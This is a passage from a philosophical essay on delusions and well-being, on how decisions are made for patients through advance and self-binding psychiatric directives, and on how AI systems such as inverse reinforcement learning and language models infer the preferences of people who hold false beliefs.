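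These findings can help a defender of full-information theories. Someone who learns that he has been psychotic and concludes that he is worthless has replaced one false belief with another. A *fully* informed self would know that the contempt is unjustified, so the insight paradox may show only that partial information is harmful.

This reply works for stigma, but some of the bad news is true. Martin did accuse an innocent man for years, and his illness may return. Employers and acquaintances may treat him worse if they find out. Martin-Plus would know all of this more vividly than any recovered patient. If Ruth has spent thirty years on a mission that nobody gave her, she would still have lost those years after correcting her beliefs about mental illness.

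### Delusions that protect people

Some delusions also give people a sense of meaning or purpose that they lose on recovery. In a 1991 study, Glenn Roberts gave people with elaborate delusions two questionnaires about meaning and purpose. On one item in a questionnaire of this kind, people say whether they would rather never have been born or have nine more lives just like this one. Gunn and Bortolotti report in *Can delusions play a protective role?* that the deluded patients scored higher than patients in remission, and higher than rehabilitation nurses and people training to be Anglican priests, who might be expected to have a strong sense of purpose.

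Roberts compared different people, so the patients in remission may have had less sense of purpose all along. In 2008, Bergstein and colleagues studied the transition into remission, measuring how far patients felt that their lives were understandable, manageable and worth the effort. People with acute delusions felt this no less than normal, and their sense of meaning may even have been stronger. As they went into remission and realized that they had been psychotic, both their sense of meaning and their well-being fell.

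These questionnaires measure whether people *feel* that their lives have a purpose. Ruth would score high on them, although she is doing badly according to Heathwood's theory. A philosopher who thinks that only experience matters would take her score much more seriously. But Heathwood can also count the loss as real if Ruth wants her life to feel meaningful and finds that it no longer does.

Gunn and Bortolotti describe interviews with four people who had active delusions. They argue that the delusions had protected three of the four, at least for a while. Andrew had suffered for years in a job where managers intimidated him, and he eventually became too ill to work. He then came to believe that God had chosen him as a messenger to right the world's injustices. The belief explained why he had suffered and restored his sense of power.

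Barbara's husband left her after a series of affairs, and she took an overdose. She then began to receive messages from God, who told her that she was loved and forgiven. This was a relief at first, but she came to believe that she was allowed only water, fruit and vegetables and that the Devil had made everyone else. She stopped seeing her family and gave away her money, and the hospital eventually detained her. When her euphoria faded, she went home and cried every day for months. At one point she wished she could give up her immortality and be normal, but later decided she would rather be God's child, even in pain.

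The third person, Alison, had a neighbor who spread false accusations about her. One night Alison was about to take an overdose when she seemed to hear, through the wall, a police officer telling the neighbor that he suspected her of framing Alison. Alison concluded that somebody believed her, and she threw the pills away.

Three interviews can't show how often delusions protect people. Gunn and Bortolotti did not set out to study protection, and they inferred much of it from what people told them afterward. They claim only that delusions can protect people in the short term, and they think Barbara's delusion later became a cause of her distress. But people whose delusions do them little harm rarely see a psychiatrist, so studies of patients may underestimate how many people benefit.

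### Doing what an informed self would want

Alison-Plus would have known that there was no police officer, but she would still have wanted Alison to throw the pills away. She surely would not have wanted anyone to come in at that moment and explain that the voice wasn't real. Alison's false belief led her to do what her informed self would have wanted.

Full-information theories can accept this without contradiction, because they don't imply that the actual person should receive the information. An advisor can want the person to learn a fact now, later or never.

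People can also want much of what their informed selves would want without accepting the facts behind it. Martin might take his tablets to please his daughter, and Ruth might give up fasting because her doctor is worried about her heart. In the two meta-analyses, the desire for treatment was not clearly linked to depression or lower quality of life, which gives some support for approaching people this way. But if the tablets work, Martin will lose his belief in the poison before long, and his daughter can only help decide who is with him when that happens.

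For Ruth, the order of events may matter more. Gunn and Bortolotti warn that simply talking someone out of a delusion, especially in a crisis, may leave the person worse off than the delusion did. They suggest that something else may have to protect the person in its place. Ruth-Plus might therefore want Ruth to have closer friends at the hospice, and some work she enjoys, before she begins to doubt the mission. Ruth-Plus would also want Ruth to meet people who have recovered from psychosis and don't despise themselves for having had it.

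There are good reasons to correct a delusion even when it comforts someone. Barbara's belief comforted her at first, but she ended up starving herself, and nobody could have predicted that at the beginning. Some goods also require knowing the truth. Martin can't apologize to his neighbor while he believes in the poison, and Ruth is unlikely to look for a new purpose while she thinks she has one. If she later discovers that her family was humoring her, she may stop trusting them. She may also want to know the truth for its own sake, even if it makes her unhappy, and an advisor who cared only about her mood would ignore that.

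The studies of approval covered patients' views of admission and treatment, and the studies of insight measured their mood and symptoms. None recorded whether recovered patients, looking back, would rather have kept the delusion. Most might prefer to have lost it even if they were sadder than before, and their answers would be better evidence about Ruth-Plus than any depression score.

The harm that insight can do is a particular problem for Brandt. Martin's daughter can work out what Martin-Plus would want without telling Martin anything, but Brandt would need to know how Martin himself responds to the facts. The surest way to find out is to tell him, and if the facts devastate him, he can't unlearn them. His response may also be a poor guide to what is good for him. Brandt ruled out artificially induced moods, but that doesn't rule out despair caused by the truth. If learning the facts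 about her life ended Barbara's desire to go on living, Brandt would have to call that desire irrational.

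## Earlier wishes and deeper values as a guide to what a patient wants

Martin's daughter can ask what he said about doctors and drugs before he began to suspect his water, and what has mattered to him for most of his life. This evidence comes from his actual past, so she doesn't have to guess what Martin-Plus, with unlimited knowledge, would want, or tell Martin anything that might devastate him. Courts and doctors in many countries already decide for patients in roughly this way. But someone still has to choose which part of the past counts, and decide what to do when the patient now disagrees with it.

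### Three standards for deciding for someone else

Under the *best interests* standard, whoever decides for a patient chooses what is best for the patient. Under *substituted judgment*, they make the decision the patient would make if able to consent. In *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons*, Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019) recommend substituted judgment, which is the standard in Germany and several American states. Most other jurisdictions use best interests. In principle, the best interests standard can take account of the patient's wishes, but clinicians often interpret it as whatever treatment is medically indicated. In *Mental health law and the UN Convention on the rights of persons*, Szmukler, Daw and Callard (2014) propose a "subjective" version that gives the most weight to the patient's values, which brings it close to substituted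 judgment.

The newest standard comes from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors how countries apply the UN convention on those rights. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee called for decisions about adults to be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests when significant efforts fail to determine what the person wants.

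One of Scholten and colleagues' invented cases shows how much the standards can differ. Daniel, a 23-year-old with schizophrenia, stops taking his medication and becomes psychotic. In the hospital, he shouts at the psychiatrist that she wants to poison him, and he refuses all drugs. His sister then produces an *advance directive*, a document he wrote while well about how he wanted doctors to treat him in a future crisis. He had asked them not to use older antipsychotics such as haloperidol, because of their side effects, and to give him a low dose of a newer one such as olanzapine.

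| Standard | Question | Likely answer for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | What would be best for him? | Whichever drug his doctors expect to work best, possibly haloperidol |
| Substituted judgment | What would he choose if he could consent? | A low dose of olanzapine or a similar drug |
| The UN committee's approach | What are his will and preferences? | No drug, because he is clearly refusing |

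Because many patients have no directive, Scholten and colleagues rank the evidence for what a patient would choose. A directive comes first, followed by treatment wishes the patient expressed while competent, and then the patient's values and commitments. The patient's medical interests come last, and only as a clue to what the patient would have wanted. A decision-maker may move down the list only if the higher-ranked evidence is missing, unclear or ambiguous. A clear refusal in a directive therefore stands even if it is bad for the patient.

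Substituted judgment still involves a hypothetical person, but one much closer to the patient than Railton's advisor is. To be competent, Daniel would have to stop believing that the psychiatrist wants to poison him, but he wouldn't need to know everything about olanzapine. The competent Daniel might therefore refuse a drug that Daniel-Plus would want him to take. This makes the standard a good way to respect Daniel's choices, including his mistakes, but a less reliable guide to what is good for him.

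### Will and preference

The committee did not explain how a person's will differs from their preferences. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests that the will rests on a person's "deeply held, reasonably stable and reasonably coherent personal values", whereas a preference is what the person currently says they want. The two usually agree, but when they conflict over a serious decision, Szmukler gives priority to the will. On this view, Daniel's directive expresses his will, so giving him olanzapine could respect his "will and preferences" better than leaving him untreated.

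German lawyers make a similar distinction. They call what people want while able to give valid consent their *free will*, and what they want while unable to do so their *natural will*. In *Das kombinierte Modell der Entscheidungsassistenz*, Scholten, Gather and Vollmann (2022) put what the patient laid down in advance, or would probably have chosen, ahead of the natural will. When the two conflict, they allow forced treatment only if it is also proportionate and someone independent reviews it.

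The German and English terms don't always classify wants the same way. The German distinction depends on the person's condition when they want something, while Szmukler's depends on how deep and lasting the underlying values are. Under the German distinction, a man with capacity who refuses an operation on a whim exercises his free will, even if the whim is foreign to his values. Ruth's devotion to her mission is deep and lasting, but if her delusion left her unable to consent to an antipsychotic, a German lawyer would class her refusal as natural will.

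Both distinctions lead to the same answer for Martin. He has always valued safety and his daughter, and he refuses the drug only because of his belief about the poison. Nora's case is harder because she has long and consistently ranked thinness above survival. To exclude that ranking from her will, Szmukler would have to rely on what she valued before she became ill, or show that the ranking conflicts with her other values.

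### Interpreting people changes them

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that we shouldn't equate the best interpretation of someone's will with the most accurate one, because interpreting people changes what they want. In his example, Huizi isn't sure what he wants to eat. Zhuangzi mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and Huizi decides that fish would be perfect. Skowron thinks Huizi formed this desire himself in response to the suggestion, so saying that he had unconsciously wanted fish all along would wrongly credit Zhuangzi with discovering it.

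Deeper commitments can form in the same way. Skowron imagines someone who stays up all night talking with a friend about whether to get divorced. She begins in real doubt and ends with a firm decision. Later she may say that she had wanted a divorce without knowing it, but that would hide the change that happened during the conversation.

Such influence can also be abusive. Skowron describes a carer who asks, "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever a dependent person shows some independence, but never when the person gives in. After years of this, the person may no longer want to be independent. The carer's report of what the person wants would then be accurate, and it would be the best interpretation if accuracy were all that mattered. Skowron concludes that the process matters too, including whether the interpreter offered new options and respected the person's rights under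 the convention.

Ruth's family could do something similar without meaning harm. If they have asked her every morning for years what God wants her to do that day, they may have helped keep the mission at the center of her life. They could then truthfully report that nothing matters more to her. A doctor who asks whether she has ever thought of training as a nurse would also influence her, but would give her another option.

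The objection is weaker against records of earlier wishes. If Martin told his daughter ten years ago that he never wanted to take haloperidol again, her questions today can't change what he said. But she may misremember it, and she still has to decide how it applies to a drug he had never heard of. Skowron adds that statements about what people *would* want depend on which imaginary situation we consider most similar to the real one, and that judging similarity requires a view of what is important. To work out what a competent Martin would choose, for example, his daughter has to decide whether he would still distrust officials.

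### The dispute over capacity tests

Szmukler would allow involuntary treatment only if a patient's decision-making capacity is impaired and support has failed to restore it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects impaired capacity as a ground for such treatment. It objects to removing people's right to decide because of their diagnosis, because their choice seems bad, or because an assessor thinks they can't understand or weigh the relevant information. The committee argues that such tests discriminate against disabled people in practice, and that assessors presume they can accurately judge how someone's mind works. It wants states to offer support with decisions instead, and to respect people's choices even in a crisis. It also defends people's right to take risks and make mistakes.

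As part of the history behind this position, Szmukler and colleagues describe guardianship orders that courts made without the person's knowledge. These orders removed many rights at once, had no time limit and could not be appealed. Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments in favor of respect for will*, answers Szmukler by arguing that a capacity assessment can't settle whether one of a person's preferences should prevail over another. *Held but not healed*, an article from April 2026, makes the related complaint that when clinicians and courts decide best interests, they put their own idea of what is good for patients in place of the patients' understanding of safety, dignity and recovery.

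Critics reply that a capacity test need not discriminate. Szmukler and Bach (2015), in *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections*, point out that ordinary mental health laws let doctors treat people by force because they have a mental disorder and pose a risk, even though people with physical illnesses may refuse treatment if they have capacity. Szmukler therefore proposes one law for everyone, whether a patient's confusion comes from schizophrenia, a head injury or a bad reaction to a drug. Such a law would not single out psychiatric patients, but assessors could still apply it unfairly.

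The committee's worry about reading minds seems to count against its own standard too. Someone who interprets Daniel's will and preferences must also make claims about his mind, probably from less structured evidence than a capacity interview provides.

The committee supports advance planning, but Scholten and colleagues argue that its position makes directives useless when patients most need them. If doctors must always respect a patient's current choices, a directive can take effect only when the patient can't express a clear preference, as in a coma. People in a psychotic or manic crisis usually express very clear preferences, and these are the ones they wrote the directive to guard against. The committee answers that people can specify in the directive when it should take effect, without any finding that they lack capacity. Scholten and colleagues doubt that this works, because the committee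 would still have to explain why a clear refusal today does not cancel what the person wrote last year.

According to Scholten and colleagues, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gives the committee's interpretation considerable weight but does not consider it binding. The court found that the convention contains no general ban on acting against a disabled person's natural will when illness limits their ability to decide for themselves.

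### Agreeing in advance to forced treatment

A *self-binding directive* is an advance directive in which a patient asks doctors to treat them during a future episode, even if the patient refuses at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without following them to his death.

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions for bipolar disorder. During one manic episode, he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. His family can recognize the beginning of an episode, but at that stage P resists treatment and seems too much in control for doctors to detain him. When he is well, he says that they always step in too late. Gergel and Owen propose the following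 procedure for people like him:

1. While well, the patient writes the directive together with a clinician who knows how previous episodes went. The patient must have capacity and be free from pressure.
2. The patient lists the signs that an episode is starting. P's list includes fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going traveling and talking about philosophical questions.
3. When these signs appear, the clinical team offers the treatment that the patient and clinician agreed on.
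4. If the patient refuses, assessors test the patient's capacity at once, using the list as part of their evidence.
5. If the patient lacks capacity, doctors detain and treat the patient as agreed, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees this.

P can cancel or change the directive only while he has capacity. He wrote it because he expects to refuse treatment when manic, so if that refusal could cancel it, the directive would fail in the situation it was meant for. But if P showed all the signs on his list and still had capacity, he could still cancel it.

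The original Dutch law, which took effect in 2008, seems not to have required this second test of capacity. Gergel and Owen cite a Dutch example in which doctors could detain and treat a woman for six weeks if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner. Suppose each sign has a 5% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any given fortnight, independently of the others. The chance of seeing two or more in a fortnight is then

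1 − 0.95⁸ − 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 5.7%

Over a year's 26 fortnights, the chance that this happens at least once is about 78%. The signs aren't independent, since someone who gives a dinner party is also likely to spend more. But the example shows why the list should lead to an assessment and not directly to a locked ward.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed a 2017 survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought self-binding directives were definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against them.

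Gergel and colleagues then examined the reasons 565 of these people gave in their own words. Among the 463 supporters who explained their view, 411 (89%) mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One wrote that they want to die when depressed and don't when well, and that it would be unfair for doctors to let the depression overrule the plan. Others saw the directive as a way of keeping control. One who had given staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

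Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 33 had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Twenty-six thought that their decisions when unwell could still be valid, and 26 objected that a directive could threaten their autonomy or rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another reported enjoying being manic, feeling productive and making progress in life during those periods, but didn't expect any psychiatrist to believe this.

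These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only 5.6% of the mailing list, including carers, completed the survey, and those who gave reasons were mostly white, female and well educated. The main question also began with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea, and it referred to respecting a care plan without mentioning force. But about 36% of the supporters who gave reasons had themselves experienced detention in hospital, compared with 25% of the opponents.

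There is also little sign that patients would use directives to reject psychiatry altogether. Scholten and colleagues found that none of the 402 psychiatric directives analyzed in American, British and Indian studies refused all treatment. However, most patients who want a directive have not written one. In one American survey, 66% to 77% of patients wanted to complete a directive if they had help, but only 4% to 13% already had one. In a trial with 469 participants, 61% of those offered sessions with a facilitator completed a directive, compared with 3% of the control group.

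The Netherlands has had the same problem with self-binding directives. Dutch patients' organizations had asked for the law, but few people have completed a directive, and doctors rarely use one to provide compulsory care. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to a lack of knowledge and support, and partly to long, complicated legal procedures, which a new law in 2020 did not simplify.

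Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had such directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Several said the directives allowed treatment to start before a patient became dangerous. One psychologist had treated a woman whose recovery could take twice as long if medication was delayed, and her directive let the staff start it sooner. The policy expert had seen patients who continued treatment voluntarily because having a directive reassured them. But interviewees also mentioned instructions that hospitals couldn't carry out, documents that nobody could find in a crisis, and patients who felt let down when staff ignored their wishes. The researchers recruited the patients through their clinicians, so they may have missed people whose directives had gone badly wrong.

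### When there is no record

P has twenty admissions to learn from, but if this is Martin's first episode, he has none. He has never taken an antipsychotic and may never have said anything about psychiatry. His daughter would have to start with his values, and these don't settle what he would want. He loves his independence, which the illness threatens, but he hates feeling drowsy, a likely side effect of the drug.

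Scholten and colleagues think that some information about a patient's beliefs and values is likely to be available in psychiatry. They are probably right, but someone could know a lot about Martin without knowing what he would say about this drug. When there is little evidence of what he would say, his daughter may mistake her own wishes for his. She could also consider how many recovered patients approve of their treatment, but that would be evidence about other people.

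Some patients with anorexia became ill as children, so a decision-maker who relied on the values they held before the illness would be using a child's values to decide how an adult should live.

### When the delusion is the record

Suppose Ruth has believed in her mission for thirty years. Her devotion to it is deeply held, stable and coherent, so by Szmukler's definition it looks like part of her will. If she refuses an antipsychotic because it might silence God, her refusal fits her will, and relying on her deeper values preserves the delusion.

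Gergel and Owen give P's well self authority over his manic self partly because the values he holds when well are consistent over time, and mania only interrupts them. They also argue that he returns to those values and can compare the two states. Neither argument helps Ruth's doctors. Her devotion has been consistent, so if a drug freed her from the delusion for a month, that month would look like the interruption. She also has no recent well self to consult.

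Her doctors could go back further, to what she wanted at twenty-five. But those wishes would then override what she wants now, after thirty more years in which she has come to love people at the hospice whom she hadn't met at twenty-five. Her earlier values also might not return if she recovered.

Szmukler allows that a person with a long-standing psychosis may have acquired a new and authentic will, provided that it is stable, coherent and corresponds reasonably well to the real world. The last condition might exclude Ruth's mission, but applying it means comparing her beliefs with the facts, as a full-information theorist would. It is also unclear how strict the condition should be. Ruth's reason for living as she does may not correspond to the real world, but her life does in most respects, since she pays her rent, keeps her appointments and is kind to the dying.

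A directive could even strengthen the delusion. Ruth might write that if she ever doubts her mission, her family should ignore the doubts and keep her away from doctors. Gergel and Owen's procedure offers some protection. Doubting a mission is not a sign of incapacity, and Ruth could cancel the directive while she had capacity. Assessors would also have to ask whether she had capacity when she wrote it. But if they looked only for consistency with her past, they would treat her first doubts as a symptom.

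### When the change of mind is real

People also change their minds for ordinary reasons and forget to update their directives. Suppose Martin recovers from his first episode and writes a directive asking for olanzapine. Over the next two years he gains a lot of weight and tells a friend that he would rather risk another episode than take the drug again. When he relapses, he refuses olanzapine because he thinks the neighbor has tampered with it, and he also mentions his weight.

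If an assessor finds that Martin lacks capacity, doctors will turn to the directive, which does not reflect what he wanted when he was last well. Scholten and colleagues rank a clear written instruction above a remark to a friend. That order makes sense when the two date from the same period, but Martin made the remark more recently, while he had capacity, so it seems better evidence of his wishes.

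A yearly review would catch some of these changes, and so would asking Martin's friends before treating him. Doctors could also ask whether his objection makes sense without the delusion. His worry about weight does, and he first raised it while he was well, so they have good reason to look for a different drug. If he had first mentioned his weight on the day he relapsed, doctors would find it much harder to tell whether he had changed his mind or was looking for another reason to refuse.

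## How AI systems infer the preferences of people with false beliefs

Many AI systems infer what people want from their choices. But choices also depend on beliefs, so such a system can mistake the effect of a delusion for a preference. Software that orders Martin's groceries, for example, may have only a list of what he has bought, while his daughter can ask him what he wants and compare his answer with what he said years ago.

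### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to score well on a *reward function*, which gives a number to each thing that might happen. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with someone's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

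To work backwards, a system needs a rule that connects wants with actions. A common one is

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected value of the action)

where α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, the person almost never slips.

The expected value of an action depends on what the person believes it will lead to. The usual shortcut is to assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Economists call this *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. It lets the system estimate the probabilities from data, so the system only has to infer what the person wants. The assumption is reasonable for commuters who drive the same road every day, but Martin's beliefs don't match the real probabilities.

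### Martin's bottled water

Suppose bottled water costs Martin £3 a day more than tap water, and he buys it every day. Let *t* be what bottled water is worth to him for its own sake, *H* how bad he thinks a day of drinking poisoned water would be, both in pounds, and *p* his probability that the tap is poisoned. Buying the bottles makes sense to him if

*t* + *pH* ≥ 3

A model that assumes true beliefs sets *p* to zero, because the water is clean. It therefore infers that Martin has a taste for bottled water worth at least £3 a day. Random mistakes are an unlikely explanation for his purchases. If he had no such taste and α were 1 per pound, he would buy the bottles by mistake on about 4.7% of days, and seven days in a row with a probability of about one in 2 billion. The longer he fears his tap water and buys bottles, the more probable a strong taste for bottled water becomes under this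 model. It keeps supplying the bottles and may look for a brand he would like more.

A second model assumes that Martin is 90% confident his tap water is poisoned and has no special taste for bottled water. His spending then implies only that *H* is above 3/0.9, or about £3.33 a day. Almost anyone would pay that to avoid poison, so on this model Martin's preferences are ordinary. If his tap water is safe, he is wasting £3 a day, and it would be useful to test it.

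His behaviour after the test is harder to interpret. One clean result that he trusts lowers his belief to 32%, and he should then keep buying bottled water if *H* is above £9.33. A second lowers it to 2%, which raises the threshold to about £123. He may well think being poisoned is worse than losing £123, so buying bottles could still be sensible. A model given only his purchases might infer that he had liked bottled water all along.

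The model would learn more from what Martin drinks at his daughter's house, where the neighbor can't reach the pipes. Suppose it considers him equally likely to love bottled water or to fear the neighbor. It expects him to accept a glass from his daughter's tap 90% of the time if he fears the neighbor, but only 5% of the time if he loves bottled water. If he drinks one glass, the probability that he fears the neighbor rises from 50% to about 95%. Rawat and Rust cite a related proof that observing someone in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences can identify the person's rewards up to a constant.

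### Why behavior alone is not enough

Everything Martin has done is also consistent with his liking bottled water only in his own kitchen, though that is implausible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such alternative explanations always exist. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all of the person's errors and biases. Even knowing what Martin would do in every possible situation would not reveal his reward function, because for any reward function, some planner produces exactly his behavior. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behavior regardless.

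| What the model assumes about Martin | What it infers from his purchases | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| He knows that the tap is clean | Bottled water is worth at least £3 a day to him | Supplies bottles |
| He is 90% sure of the poison | A day of poisoned water would cost him more than £3.33 | Tests the tap |
| He always picks what he wants least | He would rather have tap water | Cancels the bottles |
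| He buys by reflex, whatever he wants | Nothing | Has no reason to do anything in particular |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. A program that reproduces Martin's behavior needs only a few more lines to become "he wants to do exactly what he does" or "he wants nothing". A realistic account is longer because it has to specify which mistakes he makes and how large they are. Reversing both his wants and his planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so the theory that Martin wants to be poisoned but is very bad at bringing it about is about as simple as the true explanation.

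Their poker example shows that the same action can fit opposite desires, depending on what the person believes. Alice holds a full house and will lose only if Bob has four tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has them. Examining how she reached her decision could show which is true, if we could tell what the parts of her brain represented.

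Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, which observation can't supply. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, which is why the last two rows of the table look absurd. So we can still know what Martin wants, but the theorem means that whoever builds the system has to assume that a man who avoids his own tap is more likely to be mistaken than to have a strange taste. That is easy to assume about Martin, but Ruth's behavior fits both a woman who wants to obey God and a woman who wants the life she has built around obeying, and those wants would call for different kinds of help.

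### Modeling what the person believes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, were among the first to infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. Their program was given the path of a simulated person through a small grid of restaurants. In one example, she took a long route to a vegetarian cafe and passed a noodle shop that was closed. She might have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or she might have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program kept both explanations, and it inferred a stronger liking for noodles the surer she was that the shop was open. In another example, she chose doughnuts on two days out of three, but the program still assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe, because it allowed for temptation.

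A different approach is to learn someone's beliefs from tasks where the goal is already known. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win, so their serves reveal what they think works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a study in which 12 people played a spacecraft-landing game. The program first learned each player's mistaken beliefs about how the controls worked, then used them to work out where the player was trying to go and sent the spacecraft there.

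The player presumably welcomes that help. If software treated Martin the same way, it would work out that he orders bottles to get safe water, and it would pour him a glass from the tap. He would get what he wants, but he would think somebody was trying to kill him. Reddy and colleagues also found that several sets of beliefs could often explain the same actions. One of their remedies was to allow only beliefs in which each action has a result that some action could really produce. That helps with confusing controls, but it would rule out Martin's delusion, because nothing he can do with his tap will produce the neighbor's poison.

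Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's errors from data instead of specifying them in advance. They still had to assume that a person plans similarly in similar situations, and either that some of the person's goals are known or that the person's behavior is close to the best possible. Learning the errors could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network they used for this introduced inaccuracies that outweighed the gain. Assuming near-best behavior is also risky when a person has delusions. Martin's purchases come closest to the best possible if he loves bottled water, so the assumption favors that wrong explanation.

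In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask people to compare short clips of behavior. They assume that a person scores a clip by adding the rewards in it to the rewards they expect to follow. Suppose Martin prefers a clip of himself opening a bottle to one of himself drinking from the tap. The method can attribute this to what he expects to happen after the second clip ends, rather than to a dislike of the drink itself. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, the method recovers a person's goals even if the person's expectations are wrong. But it separates goals only from beliefs about what comes next, and Ruth's error is about what is happening now. If she and an observer watched the same clip of her fasting, only she would see someone obeying an instruction.

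### Recent work and language models

More recent methods relax some of these assumptions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who judge an AI system's behavior without seeing all of it. Given an exact model of how these people form beliefs and turn them into feedback, the system can infer their values, except for a remaining ambiguity that the paper describes. For Martin, such a model would require a theory of delusions, which psychiatrists still lack. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's way of acting stays fixed while the system observes them, so its method would suit Martin if he gradually came to trust his tap.

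Researchers also combine these methods with language models, as in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together while looking at it from different sides. The robot doesn't know the person's goal. A language model lists what the person would plausibly do for each possible goal, compares the lists with what the person has done, and updates the probability of each goal.

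In Martin's case, a language model could suggest poison as one of many reasons for avoiding a tap, without anyone having to think of it in advance. It could also reject the theory that Martin longs to be poisoned, since it has learned from human writing what people usually want. The normative assumptions then come from that writing and from the company that trained the model, and they are harder to inspect than a line in a program. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that older methods have the advantage of representing beliefs and desires as separate variables. A programmer can change Martin's 90% to zero, leave his desires alone and calculate what he would do, which applies belief replacement to a model of Martin rather than to Martin himself.

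Inferring that a user holds a false belief is useful only if the system adapts its response. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between programmers and AI agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or wrong about the task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In one illustration, a user sees an error message, thinks a software package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment, so reinstalling the package doesn't fix the error.

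Ruan and colleagues then tested six models on 390 invented cases of this kind. The models usually gave better solutions when told to infer the user's beliefs first and use them in the answer. The average gain for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 13 points. But a programmer who learns that the package was there all along will probably be grateful, and the benchmark's users have no long-standing reason to distrust the answer.

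Some models have trouble recognizing that a person believes something false. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten openly downloadable models statements such as "I believe that X" and then asked whether the speaker believed X. The correct answer is always yes, but when X was false, the models said yes only 48% of the time on average across four expressions of belief, largely because they checked the fact instead of answering the question. Telling the models not to check facts raised this to 81%. The five largest models did well when speakers were up to 80% confident. When speakers were 100% confident of something false, the kind of certainty that usually accompanies delusions, accuracy fell by between 18% and 48%, depending on the model.

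This mistake would again produce the wrong model of Martin. If he says "I'm certain my water is poisoned" and an assistant records only that the water is clean, it has set *p* to zero and will have to attribute the bottles to his taste. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models or allow any conversation, so an assistant that talks with Martin every day might do better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

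A system that has separated Martin's wants from his errors could act on what he would want without the errors. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and that it should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so a helper who knows where it is should give him box B.

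This closely resembles an ideal advisor theory, as Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson pointed out in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). They think a version for a single person faces Sobel's objections about comparing different lives, and one reply they consider is to replace the single advisor with a parliament of versions of that person who have lived differently. But Railton was explaining what a person's good is, and a philosopher doing that can stipulate that Martin-Plus knows everything. Yudkowsky wanted instructions for a machine, so in his proposal "knew more" can only mean knowing what the AI takes to be true. If the AI is wrong about the water, its extrapolated Martin will be wrong too.

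Knowing more is certain to correct Martin's delusion only if the AI uses belief replacement rather than evidence exposure, and thinking faster might only help him defend it. Extrapolating people toward who they wish they were carries a different risk. Nora may wish she had more willpower around food, and an AI that extrapolated her in that direction would amplify the value that is killing her.

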